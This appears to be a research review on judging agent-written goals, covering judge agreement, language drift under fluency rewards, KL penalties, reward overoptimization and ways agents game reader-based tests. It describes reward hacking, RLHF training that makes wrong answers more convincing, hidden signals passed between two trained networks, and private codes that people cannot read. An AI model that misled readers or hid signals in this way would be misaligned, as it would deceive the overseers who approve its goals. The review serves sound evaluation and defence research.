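Models look more useful when they can examine attempts and run the tests themselves. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro. In the first, AI agents investigated suspicious tasks and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five engineers reviewed each of those tasks. The first review classed 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as broken, and the second classed 249. When the agents named a type of fault, the engineers' choices overlapped with theirs 74% of the time. So the agents found most of the broken tasks but were more lenient than the engineers.

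Verdicts also depend on how much of the attempt the judge can see. MAGE rewards its agent when GPT-5.4 judges a task successful from the instruction and the last five screenshots. Yoon and colleagues found that these verdicts matched the automatic checks of OSWorld, an established benchmark, on 91 of 114 attempts (79.8%). Most disagreements involved tasks with several conditions, where the final screenshots didn't show every change. These errors aren't caused by the instruction's wording, and judges who can watch the whole recording should make fewer of them.

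The study doesn't report kappa, and 79.8% agreement is consistent with very different values of it. If GPT-5.4 and the automatic checks each counted 40% of the attempts as successes, kappa would be about 0.58. If each counted 85%, it would be about 0.21. The study compared GPT-5.4 with automatic checks on existing benchmark tasks, so it also doesn't show whether people would agree with GPT-5.4 about the tasks it wrote itself.

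Agreement between human and model judges doesn't mean much unless they work independently. In part of *SWE-Cycle* (2026), annotators decided whether a model judge or an automatic script had given the correct verdict. This finds a judge's mistakes efficiently, but people who have seen a verdict may be more inclined to accept it. Repeated runs of one model aren't independent either, because they are likely to misread a goal in the same way.

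### When the judges agree but the agent differs

Judges who agree can all be wrong about what the agent means. For example, an agent might write "put the sliced apple in the fridge" when its reward is for putting the potato there. If half of the recordings show the apple going into the fridge and the other half show the potato, the judges will accept the apple recordings and reject the potato ones, so their kappa will be close to 1. The agent's test will give the opposite verdict every time, so its kappa with the judges will be −1.

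A study of agreement must therefore include the agent's success judgements. For "tidy the kitchen", the researcher could start with the 70 recordings on which the two judges agreed. If the agent is really rewarded for moving the knife, the results might look like this:

| | Agent's test says success | Agent's test says failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges say yes | 36 | 4 |
| Both judges say no | 15 | 15 |

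The 15 recordings that only the agent's test accepts are the most useful for working out what the goal means to the agent. If they all show the knife ending up on the floor or the counter, the researcher has a good idea of that meaning. The same check would catch the household agent that described a playlist with songs but saved an empty playlist as its test.

The researcher can summarise the results by calculating kappa across all the recordings for every pair of judges and for each judge paired with the agent's test. The table shows how to interpret some invented averages.

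| Between judges | Between judges and agent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | people and the agent interpret the goal in the same way |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | the goal is clear to people but means something else to the agent |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | the goal is loose, and the agent's interpretation is about as typical as any person's |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | the goal is loose, and the agent's interpretation is unusual |

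Colas and colleagues' check of LMA3 is the closest published example for an autotelic agent. They compared the reward function's outputs with human labels for 100 trajectories, 56 successes and 44 failures. The error rate was 9% in each direction, which works out to about five missed successes and four failures wrongly counted as successes. Agreement was therefore about 91%, and kappa about 0.82.

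This is good evidence that the reward function usually interpreted LMA3's goals as a person would. But Colas and colleagues treated the human labels as correct and don't report how often two people agreed. Some of the nine disagreements may have involved goals such as "waste food" that people could also disagree about. If two people would also have agreed only 91% of the time, the reward function did as well as another person would have.

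The sample was nearly balanced between successes and failures, which can hide a problem that arises when successes are rare. If an agent achieved a difficult goal in only 5 of 100 attempts, a reward function with the same error rates would accept four or five of the successes and eight or nine of the failures. About two-thirds of the accepted attempts would then be failures, so a supervisor who looked only at those attempts would be misled about what the goal means.

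Like execution success, agreement needs a human baseline, so judges should also assess the same recordings against human-written goals for the same outcomes. Different judges should assess the two versions, so that seeing one doesn't affect anyone's answers about the other. If average kappa is 0.45 for the human-written goals and 0.40 for the agent's, the agent's wording leaves about as much room for interpretation as a person's.

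The baseline also helps explain disagreements with the agent. If the agent's verdicts match the judges' when the judges read the human-written goal but not when they read the agent's goal, the agent's wording is probably at fault. If the verdicts don't match in either case, the reward test may be making mistakes that rewriting the goal won't fix, as MAGE's evaluator did when the screenshots left something out.

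## What happens when an agent is trained against a fluency score?

An agent rewarded for fluent text usually learns to write more fluently, but its words can still lose their ordinary meaning. A fluency score here means any measure of how normal a text looks, such as a readability formula or the text's log probability under a reference language model.

If a fluency score is part of the reward, training will raise it by any means that works, including ones that don't help a reader. The agent gains nothing by raising a score that the researcher only records during training. But if the researcher has the agent write ten versions of each goal and keeps the most probable one, or trains five agents and keeps the most fluent, this selection favours whatever happens to score well, even when the score isn't part of the reward.

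### A translation game with English in the middle

Lee and colleagues built their translation game from two small translation models. Agent A translated a French sentence into English, and agent B, which received only the English, translated it into German. Both had learned to translate from transcripts of talks and then trained on captions for about 30,000 photographs. Agent A's reward was the log probability that agent B gave to the correct German caption, while agent B learned from the German captions directly. The researchers kept the English captions out of training and used them to measure drift.

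They then added two terms to agent A's reward. One was the log probability of its English under a language model trained on Wikipedia text. The other, a grounding term, used a model that matches captions to photographs and was higher when the English fitted the right photograph. The table gives BLEU scores against human captions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Agent A's training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
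|---|---|---|
| none beyond the talks, for either agent | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| none, while agent B trains on captions | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| German reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| German and grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| German and likelihood | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| German, likelihood and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the German reward alone, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by more than half. Training only agent B achieved about three-quarters of that German improvement without any drift, raising the score to 22.37.

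The likelihood term recovered most of the lost English, and grounding recovered a little more. But the English of the agent without grounding was slightly more probable under the language model, so ranking the two agents by fluency would have wrongly put that agent first, even though its English was further from the human captions.

The agent raised its likelihood score partly by overusing common words and quotation marks, which are frequent in language models' training text but rare in captions. It used 2,438 different words across the test captions, compared with 3,046 in the human versions. It also left out details, describing a man in a black jacket looking at a table as "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by stray quotation marks. On a separate set of talk transcripts, agents trained on the German reward alone reproduced 32% of the adjectives in the human English.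 Adding a likelihood reward cut this to 21%, and also adding a grounding reward brought it back to 33%.

Losing adjectives would be a serious problem in a goal description. If "Put the sliced potato in the fridge" becomes "Put the potato in the fridge", the sentence is still fluent, but the reader no longer knows to slice the potato.

Some words also changed their meaning. One agent trained on the German reward alone wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child", and its partner still produced the German word for child. Nothing in the training data connected the two words. Lee and colleagues saw fewer substitutions of this kind with the likelihood term and none with grounding. A language model would probably still score "a punk sitting on a rock" well, because the sentence is fluent even when the person in the image is a child.

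The advantage of grounding over likelihood alone is less certain than the damage from the German reward. Each figure averages three runs, and the English scores with the Wikipedia model varied by 1 to 2 points between runs, about as much as grounding added. A paired test found the improvement significant for every language model the researchers tried, but it used only one run of each agent. The choice of language model mattered at least as much as grounding. With a language model trained on photograph captions, likelihood alone brought the English score to 25.05, and grounding raised it to 26.24. For an agent's goals, the equivalent would be a language model trained on goals that people wrote.

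### Measuring fluency and meaning separately

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used the same game to test a method with no fluency score in its reward. They copied the agent, briefly trained the copy on the task, and had it translate a set of sentences. The original agent then learned to imitate those translations, and the cycle began again. They expected a short period of imitation to pass on regular patterns of language but not the odd ones.

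They scored fluency by negative log-likelihood, which is lower for more probable text. They scored meaning by how often an image-matching model could use the English to pick the right photograph out of 20, where guessing would succeed 5% of the time. Neither score affected training.

| Training | Negative log-likelihood | Right photograph | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the game | 2.49 | 21.9% | 15.7 |
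| task only | 5.33 | 9.7% | 27.1 |
| task only, with a cap on English length | 5.04 | 18.9% | 26.9 |
| task plus practice on human translations | 2.59 | 23.7% | 27.4 |
| seeded iterated learning | 2.15 | 21.7% | 28.3 |

In each of three comparisons, the change in fluency was a poor guide to the change in meaning. Seeded iterated learning made the English more fluent than before the game, but no more informative about the photograph. Practice on human translations made the English less probable, but it identified the photograph slightly more often. The length cap nearly doubled success with the photographs but barely improved fluency.

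The photograph test was crude, since even the original English succeeded only about a fifth of the time. But English BLEU also stayed at 29.4 under seeded iterated learning, which supports the conclusion that the method made the text more fluent without bringing it closer to what people had written.

*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) also measured the probability that the trained agent assigned to human translations. Agents trained by seeded iterated learning did poorly on this measure, even though a language model assigned high probability to their own English. The first measure corresponds to the KL divergence from people to agent, and the second to the divergence from agent to people.

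An agent's English can be good halfway through training and still deteriorate later. Practice on human translations kept the English close to the human versions for about 150,000 training steps, but then the English suddenly deteriorated. Giving the practice more weight delayed this but did not prevent it. The deterioration began when the task and the practice started to pull the agent's parameters in opposite directions, though the researchers were not sure how that caused it. Combining practice with seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse. In the earlier paper, drift also returned soon after the researchers stopped seeded iterated learning, while the German continued to improve.

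### What a KL penalty limits

With a KL penalty, the standard training objective in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, is the average of

reward − β × KL(agent ‖ reference),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the reference is often the agent's starting model. In practice, training code estimates the divergence from the log ratio at each token.

The penalty discourages the agent from writing things that the reference model rarely writes, which is a useful protection against gibberish. If the divergence is at most 0.1 nats, a phrase that appears in one in a thousand of the reference model's goals can appear in at most about 4% of the agent's.

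The meaning of an agent's goals can change even when the divergence is small, for three reasons. First, the penalty is an average, so a large change in a few goals hardly affects it. In the earlier example, swapping the potato and apple goals gave a divergence of 3.74 nats for each task. If the agent makes the swap in only 1% of its tasks and otherwise writes exactly as the reference model does, the average is 0.037 nats.

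The agent can also give different meanings to phrases that people treat as equivalent. Suppose the reference model writes "put away the knife" and "stow the knife" equally often. The agent could use the first when the knife belongs in the drawer and the second when it belongs on the counter. The penalty is 0.69 nats per goal, and both goals remain clear, ordinary English.

Finally, a penalty on the instructor's text does not constrain the executor. The instructor could keep writing "tidy the kitchen" in the same situations and as often as before, while the executor learns to respond by moving the knife, and the divergence would be zero. Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game suggests that private understandings survive a KL penalty, because the speaker trained with one still did 10 points better with its partner than with people.

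### Pushing too hard on an imperfect score

Even a score that tracks quality well at first can stop doing so when a model is trained to raise it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised another language model's responses to score highly on the smaller ones.

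The smaller model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that the large model's score followed simple curves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the score was

d(α − βd) when they generated n responses and kept the best one, and

d(α − β ln d) when they used reinforcement learning.

Here α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly further optimisation undoes that gain (above, β meant the strength of a penalty). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, selection would help most at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, and the gain would fall to zero by d = 4. By the researchers' formula for the divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, 4 nats corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 responses.

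Selection alone can therefore make a score misleading, partly because some goals score well by luck. Suppose that half the variation in a fluency score reflects how readable a goal is and half is unrelated noise, both following a bell curve. A goal chosen because it scores two points above average will then be, on average, only one point more readable. But luck alone would not make the chosen goals worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to responses unlike any that the smaller reward model had learned from. For instance, if longer answers were better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after that stops helping.

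A KL penalty did not fix this. It raised the smaller model's score at a given divergence but did not improve the large model's. The effect was much like stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more divergence than selection to achieve a similar improvement, so two agents with the same divergence haven't necessarily been under the same pressure.

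More data and larger reward models both reduced the problem. Nobody seems to have plotted these curves for the fluency of an agent's goals, but Zhang and colleagues described the same pattern in the likelihood trap, where human ratings rose and then fell.

### Rare errors with very large scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a reward as the true value of a response plus an error. It proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, so enormous ones occasionally occur.

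Suppose the starting model's responses score above t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Their average score is 1.5. If the trained agent behaves the same way except that one response in 100 scores above 100, the average doubles to about 3, and the divergence from the starting model is only 0.08 nats. If instead one response in 10,000 scores above 10,000, the average is again about 3 and the divergence falls to 0.002 nats. The agent can therefore achieve the same increase in average score with less and less divergence, and if the extreme scores are all errors, its responses are no better than before.

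This cannot happen with *light-tailed* errors, where a small divergence allows only a small rise in the score. If the errors are also independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty leads to better responses. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but those they found were so improbable that using them would have greatly increased divergence for almost no gain in reward.

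Average log probability can't rise above zero, so a plain likelihood reward can't produce the unlimited high scores that the theorem requires. A learned readability model with no upper limit on its scores could. But limiting the score doesn't prevent the milder failure that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in that case were not independent of quality. The errors in fluency scores aren't independent of quality either, since repeating a word makes a goal worse and can make it more probable.

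### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they trained with a reward model alone, its score rose continuously, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. The habits the reward model encouraged spread to most responses, and even to the models' reasoning, which it did not score. Rewarding an agent for fluent goals might likewise affect its other writing.

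To fix this, they had a language model read samples during training and write penalties for bad habits as they appeared. This allowed longer training and gave better results. A similar monitor might have detected the stray quotation marks in the translation game, but it would have needed the photographs to detect that "punk" meant a child.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write stories, using a judge's scores directly as the reward. The model's repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6, and strings of meaningless symbols appeared in the middle of otherwise normal sentences. The paper's own method, which compares pairs of stories and changes the criteria as training proceeds, lowered the repetition score to 7.5. The design of the reward therefore affects whether training on a judge's verdicts makes text more repetitive.

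*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) offers an alternative to the KL penalty. It steers training towards models whose reward changes little when the model is changed slightly, because the reward tends to be more accurate for such models. This worked better than a KL penalty in a range of experiments, but none of them tested whether words kept their meanings.

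*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes how a reward model that scores written reasoning has access only to the text, so it can give a fluent, confident explanation a higher score than one that reflects how the reasoning model reached its answer. A reward for fluent goals has the same limitation if it doesn't depend on what the agent then does.

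### Feeding a readability score back into instructions

*SI-Agent* (Challagundla, Behl and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the arrangement of an instructor and an executor. One language model wrote instructions for a second, which used them to attempt tasks. A third component scored the results and the readability of the instructions, partly by asking a language model to judge them. The first model then revised the instructions, usually for 20 to 50 rounds.

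The table compares the final instructions with ones that people wrote and ones from two automated methods that used no readability score. Flesch reading ease is related to the Flesch-Kincaid grade, but a higher score means easier text. The human ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Task | Readability measure | People | Other automated methods | SI-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| school mathematics | Flesch reading ease | 62.3 | 58.1 | 67.4 |
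| questions that need a search tool | Flesch reading ease | 66.0 | 61.7 | 69.1 |
| programming | human rating | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| changing a text's style | human rating | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

SI-Agent's instructions also led to better performance than the other two kinds on all four tasks. On the mathematics problems, for example, accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 74.2% for the human instructions.

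The results suggest that instructions can become more effective without looking less readable. This outcome was not certain, because an earlier method, RLPrompt, often produced ungrammatical instructions that still worked very well.

The evidence that people could understand the instructions is much weaker. The reading-ease formula subtracts about one point for each word added to the average sentence, so shortening the average sentence by five words would account for the whole advantage on mathematics. The human ratings are more relevant, but the paper doesn't give the number of raters, and nobody tested whether readers could predict what the second model would do. Challagundla and colleagues report that readability generally fell when they removed the readability feedback, but they give no figures.

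SI-Agent also had little opportunity to develop a private code, because it revised the text of the instructions but the model that followed them did not learn from the revisions. Training the instructor and executor together would create pressure toward such a code, and this experiment did not test whether the same readability score would prevent it.

### Why use fluency scores at all?

A fixed language model can score the fluency of every goal an agent writes, at every stage of training, whereas a study with people can cover only a sample. Fluency scores are also good at detecting structural drift. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, negative log-likelihood more than doubled when the agents trained on the task alone, which would have warned anyone monitoring it that something was wrong.

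Using such a score as a reward can help too. In Lee and colleagues' game, the likelihood term improved the German as well as the English. Narrower rewards can preserve a particular feature of the text with little loss in performance. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a test on a 7-billion-parameter model that increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning during training. Rewarding the model for keeping to one language prevented this, and its results were similar in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. *Think Natively* (2025) trained a model to reason in the language of the question. Removing a similar reward raised accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English.

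Combining scores can remove some obvious loopholes. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) divides a measure of variety by the logarithm of perplexity:

(share of two-word sequences that are distinct)² / ln(perplexity).

With the invented probabilities used earlier, the combined score is 0.72 for "put potatoes in the fridge", 0.24 for its scrambled version and 0.05 for the repeated "potatoes". Unlike perplexity alone, the combined score ranks the plain goal first, but it would be less safe as a reward. It grows without limit as perplexity approaches 1, so an agent could get a very high score by writing stock phrases that the language model has memorized.

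A grounding check measures meaning, which none of these scores do, and the translation game suggests that it works best alongside a fluency score. For an agent's goals, a fixed model could read each description and try to pick the rewarded outcome from recordings of several attempts. It would have to distinguish a sliced potato from a sliced apple, which a language model scoring only the text cannot do.

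Tests on written reasoning also support adding a reader. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct answers lowered the legibility of a model's reasoning by 2.1 points. Rewarding reasoning that other models could follow helped keep it legible, with an average score of 94.1. The method used several of these other models as listeners. With only one listener, the gains in accuracy and in one measure of faithfulness disappeared.

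Whichever scores go into the reward, the researcher should keep at least one measure of meaning out of both training and selection. If the rewarded fluency score keeps rising while people's success with the goals stays flat or falls, the agent is probably learning to raise the score without making its goals easier to understand.

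## Can an agent game the tests that depend on a reader?

An agent can raise its score on any test that depends on a reader without telling people more about its goal. It doesn't have to intend this, because training on a score or keeping only the best-scoring agents favours whatever wording raises the score, as with fluency scores. The table gives the easiest method for each test.

| Test | Cheapest way to raise the score | Evidence |
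|---|---|---|
| comprehension ratings | write a clear, familiar goal that isn't the real one | experiments on answers and programs |
| execution success | choose easy goals, or describe only the easy part | mostly argument, with a parallel in programming |
| round trips | hide information that only the second leg can use | experiments on images and on a model's internal state |
| annotator agreement | write vague goals, or avoid borderline behaviour | argument |

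### Ratings reward a convincing goal

People can feel sure they understand "put the sliced apple in the fridge" even when the reward is for the potato. An agent trained on ratings could therefore replace an awkward but accurate description with a simple, false one.

The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model is trained to score well under a reward model based on people's judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes wrong outputs more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. In the other task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was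 correct and could run their own tests. The participants did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task | People's error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| questions, reward model made for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

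Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely raised the share that were correct. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less.

The question-answering results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind those results and found that the reward models never received the passage. The code also shortened the passages so much that, in about 86–88% of cases, the model being trained could not have worked out the answer from them. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly and had to earn reward by sounding correct.

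Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell while the reward rose. That pattern was also absent when they used the shortened passages with the newer model, so the missing text was not the only cause. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. They accept that optimising for human approval can encourage misleading text.

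However, the flawed set-up is realistic for ratings of goals. Someone who rates a goal without seeing the reward test can judge only how the text sounds, much like a reward model that scores an argument without the passage.

Ratings can also be unstable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between pairs of texts, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in one dataset received ratings across the entire scale. Such noise makes it unreliable to select responses by their scores. When Wu corrupted half of the preferences used to train a reward model, choosing the responses it scored highest worked no better than choosing at random, even though the scores kept rising.

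### Easy goals and missing parts

An agent can improve its execution score by choosing easier goals. Suppose people succeed 95% of the time with simple goals such as "open the fridge" and 45% of the time with complicated ones. If the agent writes equal numbers of each, the average is 70%. If nine in ten of its goals are simple, the average rises to 90%, even though the agent words both kinds the same way as before.

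A reward like the one in *Explorer-Zero* discourages goals that the solver always achieves, but a goal that is hard for the solver may be easy for a person. Comparing against human-written goals helps only partly, because people achieve very easy goals however they are worded. The researcher should instead fix a set of outcomes in advance and have every version of the agent describe all of them.

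An agent can also describe an achievable part of its goal and leave out the rest. Suppose the reward is for putting the sliced potato in the fridge and leaving the knife on the floor, but the description mentions only the potato. If the researcher scores people's attempts with the full reward test, this omission lowers the score, because few people would put the knife on the floor. But it raises the score if the judge evaluates the attempts using only the description.

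An agent can game even the full reward test by writing instructions that people can easily follow without understanding the goal. For example, anyone who follows "Pick up the knife, hold it away from the counter and let go" will leave the knife on the floor, but they may not realise that this was the aim. To detect this, the researcher can ask people, before they start, what they expect the agent to have achieved by the end.

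The programs in the study by Wen and colleagues are a parallel for partial success. The model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests. After training, some incorrect programs passed every test that people wrote. In one case, the original model's program failed the person's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's program looked better to the person because it passed all of their tests, but it was worse, passing only 26.8% of the full set.

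### Hidden signals in a round trip

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) studied two neural networks trained together. One turned aerial photographs into maps, and the other turned the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded them for recovering the original photograph and for making the maps look realistic. The recovered photographs contained details that the maps did not seem to show, such as a pattern of black dots on a roof that was plain grey on the map. The first network had hidden these details in the maps as variations too faint for people to notice.

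Training the two legs together makes this easy, because the first leg learns to leave any trace that helps the second, which in turn learns to use it. In the map experiment, the change needed to make the second leg produce a particular photograph became smaller as training continued, which suggests that the leg was becoming more sensitive to faint signals. If the second leg had been fixed, the first could still have exploited its quirks, but the second could not have adapted to help.

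Text can also carry hidden signals. An agent could write "tidy" or "tidy up", "the kitchen" or "your kitchen", and end with a full stop or without one. These three choices give eight versions of the same goal, enough to identify one of eight outcomes. A fourth choice would give sixteen, enough to pick the right goal out of ten. People would see only a vague request to tidy up. Having an outsider reword the goal between the two legs should remove most of these signals, much as ordinary image compression destroyed the recovered photographs in the study by Chu and colleagues.

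In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. The first learned to describe another model's internal state, a long list of numbers, in English, and the second learned to recover the numbers from that description. The main objective did not require the descriptions to be readable, and in some early runs they became garbled while the recovery improved.

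The researchers then used a KL penalty and trained both models on ordinary summaries before starting the round trips. The descriptions stayed readable and, in the researchers' tests, became more informative. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits the method with preventing descriptions that the second model can use but people cannot understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not seen hidden codes since making these changes, but they think enough training pressure would probably produce them eventually.

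Readable descriptions can still be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* repeated the method on a model with 7 billion parameters. One version started with honest attempts to summarize the text the model was processing, and the other with deliberately false summaries. After training, the two versions recovered 70% and 68% of the variation in the internal state, so the score barely distinguished them. But a model acting as judge rated 99.3% of the second version's claims implausible, which roughly means untrue of the text. Even in the honest version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during round-trip training.

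One likely reason is that both versions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough to recover much of the state. Similarly, if only one of the agent's goals involves the knife, a second leg could recover that goal from the word "knife" even if the rest of the description is wrong.

### Agreement depends on what the judges see

If the score is plain percent agreement, the easiest way for an agent to game it is to write a goal that almost any behaviour satisfies, such as "do something in the kitchen". Every judge will say the agent achieved it. Kappa removes that advantage, but an agent can still score well by writing a specific goal that it doesn't actually have, such as "open the fridge".

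The choice of recordings can make a loose goal look precise. Suppose two judges always agree about clear cases, half of which are successes, and answer at random, independently, when a case is borderline. If b is the share of borderline recordings, the judges agree on 1 − b/2 of them. Chance agreement is one half, so

κ = (1 − b/2 − 1/2) / (1/2) = 1 − b.

With 60% borderline recordings, "tidy the kitchen" gets a kappa of 0.4. With 10%, the same words get 0.9.

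If the recordings come from the agent's own attempts, its goals will seem to become clearer as its behaviour becomes more extreme. For example, an agent that either cleans the whole kitchen or does nothing gives the judges no borderline cases. The researcher should therefore choose the recordings independently of the agent and use the same ones for every version of it.

### When training for a reader works

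Optimising for a reader can also preserve real readability. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether each solution was correct.

The prover played two roles. It earned the most reward for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. The researchers then trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest sneaky ones, and repeated the process, so each new verifier could learn to catch tricks that had worked on earlier ones.

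OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports a test of whether this helped people. In the test, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they made 15,983 judgements in total. By the end of training, they judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the starting model, although the prover was solving many more problems. When training rewarded only correct answers, people ended up making nearly twice as many errors. But the game improved the model's accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correctness alone did.

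Rewarding only the verifier's approval did not clearly help people either. In a pilot study, their accuracy did not change significantly from one round to the next. The pilot was flawed because its ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month and could have improved with practice or become tired.

The verifier's ability also mattered. The game worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused the failures.

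These results suggest that training for a reader works best when the reward also depends on the truth and the reader gains by catching the writer's mistakes. The two networks in the map experiment gained by cooperating instead, and RLHF rewards the writer for approval whether or not the writer is right.

A reader can check the steps in a mathematical solution, but nothing in "put the sliced apple in the fridge" shows that the agent's real goal involves a potato. A verifier for goals would therefore need to see the agent's behaviour as well as the text, and judge whether they match. The agent's reward test could provide the correct answers for training the verifier, as long as the agent could not change the test.

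A separate translator might avoid the loss of performance. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) left a trained solver unchanged and taught another model to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. Accuracy was 56.9% after rewriting, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to follow.

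An agent could similarly keep a goal in its own form and have a translator write a version for people. The executor would still act on the original, so a mistranslation could mislead people without affecting the agent's performance.

### Defences and their costs

The most basic defence is to test with readers who had no part in training the agents or choosing between them. This is hard to maintain, because a researcher who changes the agent after each disappointing result gradually fits it to those readers. New readers may also share the weaknesses of the old ones. The people in the programming study had no role in training, but their tests resembled the simple ones used for the reward, so the trained model's programs could pass both.

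Using new people at each stage of training prevents them from learning the agent's private code, but it is expensive. Suppose people succeed 75% of the time with human-written goals and 60% with the agent's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a researcher needs about 150 attempts with each kind of goal. If each person makes five attempts, that takes 60 people, or 600 for ten stages. The real number would be higher, because attempts by the same person are not independent. A cheaper plan is to use a model as the reader during training and use people only at a few important stages.

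The researcher can also choose behaviours that distinguish between interpretations of a goal. The table shows which of four recordings would count as a success under each of three interpretations of "tidy the kitchen".

| Recording | The knife has moved | The knife is in its drawer | Nothing is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| knife goes into the drawer, peelings stay on the counter | yes | yes | no |
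| knife ends up on the floor | yes | no | no |
| knife is already in the drawer, everything else gets put away | no | yes | yes |
| knife and everything else get put away | yes | yes | yes |

The last recording is useless for telling the interpretations apart, because it succeeds under all of them. The other three distinguish them all. However, someone has to think of the rival interpretations first. Reviewing the attempts that the agent's test accepts can suggest some, but an interpretation nobody thinks of may go untested.

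A specificity requirement can reject vague goals. Suppose readers look at 64 varied recordings and accept 32 for "tidy the kitchen" but only 2 for "put the sliced potato in the fridge". The first goal narrows the possibilities by a factor of 2, or 1 bit, and the second by a factor of 32, or 5 bits. A minimum of 3 bits would reject the first goal.

But this would also reject goals that are meant to be broad, and it would encourage agents to add details whether or not they are true. "Put the sliced apple in the fridge" is just as specific as the potato goal. A fairer rule is to require the description to be about as specific as the reward test and to accept the same recordings.

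That check can expose a clear but false goal, and so can watching what the agent does next. If an agent writes "apple" and keeps fetching potatoes, the mismatch is evident even if readers rated the goal as clear and agreed on its meaning. But watching takes time, and poor execution can make an honest goal look false. Watching also comes too late for a supervisor who must approve a goal before the agent acts, unless the agent can first attempt it in a simulation.

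Looking inside the model for signs of deception may not avoid this delay. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models, which nobody had trained to mislead.
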